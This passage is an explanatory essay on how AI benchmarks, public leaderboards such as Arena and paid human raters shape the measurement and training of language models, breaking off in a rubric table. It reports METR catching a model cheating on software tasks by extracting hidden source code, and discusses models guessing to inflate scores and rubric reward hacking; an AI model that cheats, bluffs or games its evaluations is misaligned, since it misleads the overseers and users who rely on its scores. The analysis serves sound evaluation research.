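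In an invented example, a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it can expect 64 correct answers and 36 errors. If it says "I don't know" to the other 40, it gets 60 correct answers and makes no errors. The usual rule counts only correct answers, so a model that guesses ranks higher even though it makes 36 false statements.

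Now suppose each error costs $k$ points and "I don't know" still scores zero. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right should give it only if its expected score is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)\,k > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

An author who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold $t$ should therefore set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3, although the paper lists it as 2, apparently by mistake.

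| Penalty per error | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score if the model guesses (invented) | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 64 | 60 |
| 1/9 | 10% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 28 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −44 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | −260 | 60 |

Any penalty above a ninth of a point stops this model from guessing, so a benchmark's authors can discourage wild guesses without agreeing on exactly how bad an error is. They do need to agree on the penalty if a model is 60% sure, because it should answer under a penalty of 1 point and stay silent under a penalty of 3. A question about the dose of a medicine probably calls for a higher penalty than a pub quiz question.

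Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does, which varies with the application and the users. They propose that benchmark authors state a confidence threshold in each question's instructions, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. A model can then adjust to the threshold, so the same model could do best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on the size of the penalty.

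"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. FrontierMath, which wasn't among the ten, also gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Its instructions tell the model that it gets one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or no answer. If the model uses 660,000 tokens (pieces of words) without answering, it must submit an answer in its next step.

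Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a separate test for hallucination would be enough, because a model that never bluffs would still score lower than one that does on most of the other tests. Their proof shows only that guessing raises a model's expected score under these rules. It doesn't measure how much hallucination comes from developers pursuing such scores. Some hallucination begins earlier, because a model that has just learned to predict text makes errors about rare facts regardless of the benchmarks. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear there exactly once, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The scoring rules help explain why later training doesn't remove these errors.

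### Whether cheating counts

Authors must also decide what to do when a model gets the right result in the wrong way. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

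| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The rule METR usually applies suits an employer, who wants a job done as instructed. But it may understate what the model can do, since a model that took a shortcut might have managed without it. Leaving out the attempts that used shortcuts avoids assuming the model would otherwise have failed, but it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR had few long tasks to begin with; The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

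METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It adds that its prompts may have influenced the result, because the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### The harness

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories.

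| Reasoning effort (a setting) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best run on the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

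OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness that July, after Sol scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every step. On the public games, preserving the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings that its customers get.

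ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a common, minimal interface lets people compare models from different companies on equal terms. It also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety gives a similar reason for testing every model with the same set-up.

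People choosing a product should probably prefer the score obtained with the provider's own settings, because they will use those settings. Comparing models requires a common harness, although even that one favours models that happen to write good notes. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

People often leave out the labels when they repeat the scores. The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the press widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and admits that its own coverage did so too. The first figure comes from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain.

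Harnesses also change over time. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems and made a major upgrade to its harness in February 2026. Readers can't assume that a higher score after that date is due to the model alone.

### One number from many results

Whoever combines a benchmark's results decides how much each part counts. Epoch keeps separate FrontierMath scores for the 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the 43 much harder problems in Tier 4. The table shows two ways to merge these scores, using invented results for two models.

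| Model (invented scores) | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All problems pooled | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 72.4% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 80% | 71.3% | 75% |

Pooling gives every problem the same weight, so Tier 4 makes up only 13% of the total and model A wins. Averaging the two scores gives Tier 4 half the weight, and model B wins easily. Both methods are valid. Hilliard and colleagues made a similar choice when they took a geometric mean of their dimensions of flourishing.

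METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes 50% of the time, a success rate that METR chose. A buyer who can't check the model's work would want to know the length of task it completes far more often than that.

Comparisons with people vary in the same way. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all of its games. OpenAI, using the official records of play, estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public set. Both statements can be true, because people can solve a game and still score badly. The score compares the number of moves a player uses with a human baseline, which is the median among only those people who completed the level.

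A senior engineer in the study by Hardy and colleagues compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but is a poor way to compare the health of two people.

### How scores become targets

A score becomes a target once somebody's reward depends on it. In academic research, rewards are closely tied to benchmark scores. An AI team leader told Hardy and colleagues that a paper won't get published unless it beats the benchmark, and a PhD student described the goal in academia as pushing the number higher.

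Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that benchmarks affect what researchers study. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines seemed to do better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, so researchers shifted their attention to them. Neural networks later became the foundation of modern AI. This example was chosen with hindsight, however, and doesn't show how many bad ideas the same benchmarks rightly discouraged. Lotfi and colleagues also worry about safety, because people must first deliberate and agree on what it means for a system to be safe, whereas anyone can check whether a program has won a game.

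AI companies use test scores to advertise. OpenAI opened its launch announcement for Astra with scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. A team that expects to publish such scores, or to have its model ranked by user vote, has a reason to prepare the model for those evaluations.

A developer can train a model to do well on SWE-bench without using the benchmark's own questions. The method used to build SWE-bench works for any software project that keeps its past changes and tests, so the developer could produce thousands of similar tasks and train on those. The model might become better at repairing software, or it might mainly learn to guess what programmers' tests check for, and a higher SWE-bench score could result from either.

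Scores can also affect whether a company releases a model. OpenAI says it uses benchmark results in deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, which sets rules for severe risks. Faulty test items matter more in these decisions than in advertising, because a test that rejects correct code makes a model look less capable, and so possibly less dangerous, than it is. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, it cited the risk of underestimating or overestimating models as a reason to examine such tests carefully.

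Hardy and colleagues found a more limited influence among people who build products. One developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching it, because of a benchmark. Another participant said he got very nervous when colleagues called a model launchable because of a benchmark result. In general, a low score was more likely to prevent a model's release than a high score was to bring it about. The researchers interviewed 19 people in September 2024 and found some of them through their own networks, so the sample can't represent the industry.

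### Who pays for benchmarks

Benchmark authors earn publications and citations when other people use their tests, and a test becomes much less useful once every leading model scores well on it. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of sixty benchmarks in which this had become the norm, and note that researchers usually respond by making new tests. Authors therefore have a reason to write harder questions, but these cost more to write and check, and the companies whose models are tested are among those who can afford to pay for them.

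OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It can see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

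The public learned of the funding only when OpenAI unveiled its o3 model. Fortune (2025) reports that o3 scored just over 25% in that demonstration, while Epoch reported scores below 2% for earlier models such as GPT-4. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known who was paying.

Epoch apologised, though its two explanations differ somewhat. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote in a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money. In its later statement, Epoch added that it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both can be true if the contract forbade only naming OpenAI.

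None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Access would be an advantage even without training, because a company could use the problems to choose between versions of its model, and rivals without access could not. Epoch can use the 50 reserved problems to check. If a model did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds than on equally difficult reserved ones, that would be grounds for suspicion.

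Developers can influence a benchmark without paying for it. METR received special access to Sol, including its raw reasoning, under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. It acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

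A developer can also gain by finding fault with a test. OpenAI competes on both versions of SWE-bench that it audited, and it benefits if people blame the test when its models fail. But its audit of SWE-bench Verified included worked examples that any programmer can check, and OpenAI reported signs that its own model had seen the answers.

### What benchmarks make possible

Lotfi and colleagues criticise the dominance of benchmarks, but they also describe what AI research was like without them. Until the late 1980s, researchers had no shared standard for settling disputes between rival approaches, and the field went through repeated cycles of hype and disappointment. DARPA, the American defence research agency, and other funders then pushed researchers towards common tasks with automatic scoring. This let a small team show that its method worked better than a famous one, and a funder with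 no technical training could see the difference.

Benchmarks also let outsiders qualify a company's claims. OpenAI's announcement of Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calling it the best model the foundation had tested, so both organisations gained some publicity. Yet ARC Prize published the 62.7% next to the 99.9%, and wrote that it was not claiming Astra had reached general intelligence. Someone who read only OpenAI's description of the model would have seen neither the lower score nor the caution.

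Outside checks work best when the questions are public, because anyone can look for mistakes. But public questions and answers end up in training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Keeping them private prevents memorisation, but far fewer people can find the errors. Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 and published its corrections in June 2026. AI tools may ease this trade-off, since both Epoch and OpenAI used them to search for faulty items that would have taken a lot of work to find by hand.

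Much of the everyday value of benchmarks comes from comparing one version of a model with the next. A research scientist told Hardy and colleagues that when a score fell, his coworkers looked for the cause and sometimes found that they had made a mistake. Even a benchmark with many bad questions can help here, as long as they affect both versions about equally.

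## Public rankings based on users' votes

Visitors to Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, write the questions and decide what counts as a good answer, as benchmark authors do elsewhere. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023, and by January 2026 it had more than 5 million monthly users, according to LMArena (2026). Its rankings also matter well outside research. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff the company should be at the top of such rankings.

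### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. Visitors who can't decide can continue the conversation before voting for the first answer, the second, a tie, or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that the site chooses the pair, so a visitor can't pick a favourite model. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, asked for comparisons rather than marks because so many different people would be unlikely to apply the same marking scale.

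The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. On the Elo scale, which chess players use, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A computer searches for the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most likely. If A leads by 50 points, the power of ten is $10^{-0.125}$, or about 0.75, and A should win 1/1.75 of the comparisons, which is 57%.

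| Lead in points | Share of comparisons the higher model wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |

Two models can get ratings on the same scale without being compared directly, because the method infers their order from their results against the same other models. But a single rating can't show that a model is much better at some things than at others. Chiang and colleagues used a language model to judge answers to 30 prompts on each of several topics. GPT-4 beat Llama 2, an older model from Meta, 97% of the time on programming games and 53% on film recommendations. The gap between their overall ratings therefore depends on what visitors ask.

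Those visitors differ from typical users. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

### What a vote records

A single vote reflects everything the visitor noticed about the two answers, including their tone, length, layout and apparent helpfulness, so the vote alone doesn't show which of these determined the choice.

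Accuracy affects a vote only if the voter can recognise it. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge a sample of comparisons again, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up the facts. The students agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attribute most of this difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Such mistakes can understate a strong model's advantage. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to a small version of Llama 2 in 81% of comparisons, while the two students preferred it in 87% and 89%.

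Like a thumbs-up, a vote comes too early to reflect how the answer later affects the reader. In the site's early data, conversations averaged only 1.3 turns, so few voters saw how a model behaves over a long exchange, let alone over months of daily use. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured helpfulness and left out safety.

Users' votes contain a good deal of information about a model's ability. A draft paper on LMArena by the economist Caoui attributes 61% of the average user's estimated welfare gain to improvements in model intelligence, and the share rises to 71% for coding. Users also ask their own questions, so a developer can't simply train a model on a fixed set of answers.

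### Correcting for style

By 2024 the small, cheap model GPT-4o-mini ranked very high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site at the time, acknowledged these odd results in *Does style matter?* (2024).

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate how a model writes from what it writes. They added measures of style to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

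$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths in different units, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their answers, and $\gamma$ is how much voters favour longer answers. Dividing by the total length makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. The computer estimates $\gamma$ and the strengths together from the votes, so a model's strength no longer includes the advantage that its answers' length would give any model.

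Length mattered far more than formatting. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, and tied for first place on hard prompts.

Another correction adjusts for emojis and emotional tone, using a language model to classify the tone of each conversation. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the rate expected from a lead of 100 points. The figure may exaggerate the effect of cheerfulness, since the more cheerful models may also have been better. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

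Neither correction comes from an experiment that showed the same content in different styles. Li and colleagues warn that length and quality may go together, for instance when a model shows its reasoning, and the correction then removes some deserved credit. The correction also doesn't remove any stylistic advantage that nobody measured, such as agreeing with the visitor's opinions. The people who run the ranking decide what counts as mere style, and Li and colleagues admit that this is partly a choice.

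### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released the Llama 4 family of models, which included Maverick. The version of Maverick in the ranking was different from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the ranking site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and added the downloadable version to the ranking.

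Visitors did prefer the customised model's answers, but anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its rank got a different version. The customised version's rank also fell when Arena corrected for tone, emojis and formatting, so its style accounted for part of its original rank.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Meta had tested many private versions on the site before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 in a single month, plus 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10 private models on the main ranking between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could see how each private version scored and publish only the one it liked best.

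Singh and colleagues used records of 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers. The site doesn't name unreleased models, so the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons themselves and asked the anonymous models who had made them. The researchers acknowledge that models sometimes give wrong or inconsistent answers to this question.

The highest of many scores is usually due partly to luck, an effect known as the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The excess is about 6 points with two variants, 15 with ten, and 22 with fifty, so the first few extra tests matter most. An extra 20 points raises the expected share of wins only from 50% to 53%, but it can move a model up several places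 when scores are close.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site. They submitted the same small image model twice without telling the organisers, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The margins of error were around 20 points or more in each case, so the 17-point gap between the identical models is what chance would produce. This supports the argument about selection, because a developer allowed to keep the higher of two scores benefits from chance differences.

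Their simulation produced much larger gains, though the paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. The simulated variants differ in true strength as well as luck, so the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers let them differ.

#### Unequal access to the votes

Developers also learn from the site's data, and some get much more of it than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while the developers of 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all comparisons. The highest daily share for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

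To measure how much Arena data helps, they trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
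| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while the score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model improved on Arena's kind of question without improving in general. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a multiple-choice test would also miss a real improvement in conversation. They also found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month, which is another reason to want recent data.

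The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the rating it earned on older questions, but the questions change over time. For example, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44% between April 2023 and January 2025. In a simulation with four models, retiring one when the mix of tasks changed halfway through put the others in the wrong order.

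Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which develops models that compete in the ranking. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models too rarely.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of these findings, but part of the dispute is about definitions. LMArena rejects a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the data and puts the share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues report a similar figure to the first, 8.9%, but it covers only fully open-source models. Adding their 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

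LMArena also denies that it had a secret policy or favoured large companies. It says it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, any developer could submit variants, and it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. In the same reply, however, it promises to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the published rules hadn't made this clear. It says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

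LMArena estimates that selecting the best of 50 tested variants inflates a score by about 11 points at 3,000 votes, and that this excess shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. The estimate is plausible if the variants differ only by luck. The rating formula implies an error of roughly 6 points for a model with 3,000 votes against equal opponents, so the best of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high. The excess fades because the selection doesn't affect votes cast after the release, but the developer may already have announced its position in the ranking by then.

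A variant that visitors actually prefer keeps its advantage when new votes come in. LMArena regards that advantage as the purpose of testing. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing helps developers fit their models to the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". The argument is strong where a vote is a good guide to what people need, as when a traveller judges which of two itineraries suits her better, but weak for a question about a medicine, because the winning variant may be the one that sounds most reassuring.

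Arena's rules are now stricter. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, if visitors tested a model anonymously before its release, Arena marks the model's score "preliminary" until it collects enough new votes. A developer that wants the score listed before the full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Until at least April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let a developer choose the standing instructions its public model received during testing, but the later rules don't mention this.

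The site still has not adopted the two recommendations that Singh and colleagues considered most urgent: publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Developers may still test as many variants as the site can handle, receive the results privately, and withdraw a variant before testing ends.

### The company's own incentives

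LMArena began as a university project and is now a business with investors. CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise* reports that the company raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, citing TechCrunch, reports a further round in October 2026.

LMArena earns its money by selling evaluations, which it began doing in September 2025. Its annual revenue, projected from current sales, was $30 million that December and $100 million by the following June. Its customers are businesses and AI developers, including developers whose models it ranks. It names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with but doesn't say how much each pays.

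This gives Arena a strong reason to be fair, because customers are unlikely to pay for ratings that nobody trusts. It also has reasons to keep the largest developers happy, since they can buy evaluations repeatedly and their new models attract visitors. Chiang and colleagues saw votes rise sharply whenever a new model arrived. Visitors rate models for free, so Arena, like a chatbot company, needs them to enjoy themselves and come back.

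The complaints in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are about access and predate Arena's paid service, so they are not evidence that anyone can buy a better rank. Even if every rating were fair, Arena would gain little from persuading customers that votes are a poor guide to medical advice. It sells developers information about what voters like, which is worth more to developers who care more about votes. However, Arena's researchers published the style correction, which made the original ranking look less reliable.

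Arena has also begun to measure some things that voters easily miss. In October 2026 it introduced an alignment ranking, which counts faults such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI's models led the preliminary results.

Outsiders can partly check Arena's rankings because it publishes its ranking software and some of its data. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classifies the site as a private evaluator because it keeps parts of the process hidden. Singh and colleagues found that the released data leaves out comparisons involving private variants. Researchers can therefore recalculate ratings from the published votes, but they can't tell how many other versions a developer tried first.

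## Raters, graders and the companies that supply training data

Arena's voters work for free and ask whatever they like. Developers also pay people to judge answers under written instructions, and use those judgements to train the model.

### From a comparison to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and the base model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI then fitted a reward model to these rankings and used its scores as the reward for further training.

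The fitting treats each ranking as a set of pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that a rater will prefer the first answer. If the answer the rater prefers scores 1 point higher than the other, the predicted probability of that choice is 73% and the loss is 0.31, but if it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss as low as possible. Arena's ratings come from nearly the same formula, but a reward model can score answers that nobody has rated, so a developer can use it on millions of new answers.

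The last step trains the language model to raise its modelled reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the version that imitated the contractors. If $\beta$ is the size of the penalty and $\pi_0$ is that earlier version, the best possible result under this rule is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The gap that best fits their choices is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. OpenAI set $\beta$ at 0.02, so full optimisation would multiply the odds of giving A rather than B by $e^{42}$, more than a billion billion. Training stops well short of this, and OpenAI also mixed in ordinary text prediction to preserve the model's other skills. But training still pushes the model towards giving everyone answer A, even though 30% of raters preferred B.

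### What the raters were told

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data supplier. It chose them partly by how often their rankings matched those of its own researchers, with a rough cut-off of 75%. These raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so the screening probably doesn't explain the agreement.

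OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters that answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it changed the order of priority between training and the final evaluation. It told them to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues describe the latter two as what they really cared about. They had put off the harder question of when a model should refuse a request.

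Sensible instructions to raters can have side effects. OpenAI told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims, and its researchers suspect that this taught the model to hedge on easy questions. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved.

At first, OpenAI also asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful. It dropped that question because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. It asked narrower questions instead that raters could answer from the text alone, such as whether it contained violent content or insulted a protected group.

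Still, these ratings greatly improved the model. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models' answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% against 41%).

### Whose preferences a reward model learns

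Of the 19 OpenAI raters who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. More than 96% of the training data was in English.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned only these raters' quirks by splitting the raters into five groups, training a model on the choices of four and testing it on the fifth. It predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters it had learned from. The small gap suggests that the model learned more than individual quirks, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could predict the choices of people who would never apply for such a job, because every group came from the same pool.

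The preferences of researchers and customers also mattered. Researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts for the rankings, and OpenAI admitted those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, even if those people don't want that.

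They also doubt that a developer should always aim for the average rater's preference. When an answer mainly affects a minority group, for instance, raters from that group might deserve more weight. This would have been hard for OpenAI to arrange, since it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group. To save money, it also usually had only one person rate each comparison, so it often couldn't see where raters would have disagreed.

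### Raters who read real conversations

OpenAI now has hundreds of contractors reading ChatGPT users' real conversations, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked internal documents. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* explains that a reviewer summarises what the user was trying to do, criticises several versions of the reply and rates them from one to seven. OpenAI wants replies with less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language, and it doesn't want the model to pretend to be human. For example, ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to", according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*.

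Paid reviewers could correct for the effect of flattery on users' thumbs-up ratings, because the reviewers are not the ones being flattered. But reviewers on this project flag only obvious factual mistakes, so a plausible false claim can still get a high rating. Tom's Hardware infers that other teams check accuracy separately.

One reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. Mercor, another data supplier, warns in *Writing great instructions* that the workflow almost always changes during a project, because people find inconsistencies once they try the first few tasks. But if a developer fits one reward model to ratings from before and after a change, it averages two sets of instructions, and the result may be something nobody wanted.

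On 16 September 2026, two days after Cox's article appeared, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (Konnath, 2026), they allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. OpenAI says it removes personal information before reviewers see a conversation, but accepts that its filter misses some. After Cox's article appeared, the company pointed to a page on its website stating that humans may review content to improve its models.

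Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that Anthropic also uses human reviewers for conversations from users who have switched the setting on, and that Google's Gemini displays a notice about human review. Consent affects the training data as well as users' privacy. If people switch the setting off before they discuss an illness or a failing marriage, reviewers will see fewer of the conversations in which a bad answer does the most damage.

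### Automatic checks and rubrics

Developers do not need raters for some tasks, because a program can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run its code against a set of tests. Those tests may have the same faults as the ones in public benchmarks. A program cannot check answers to most questions about health, work or family in this way.

For these tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls it standard practice to train a model on such tasks by having another language model grade its answers against a rubric. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, is a well-known example of the format. Physicians wrote the rubric for each conversation, covering matters such as factual accuracy, safety and clear communication.

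Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for turning a rubric into a reward. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it shouldn't. The grader sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion's description fits the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

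$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

In an invented example, a woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. Answer A states three relevant facts with complete confidence. Answer B leaves one out, but tells her to check with a pharmacist because the risk depends on which tablets she takes.

| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Points for A | Points for B |
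|---|---|---|---|
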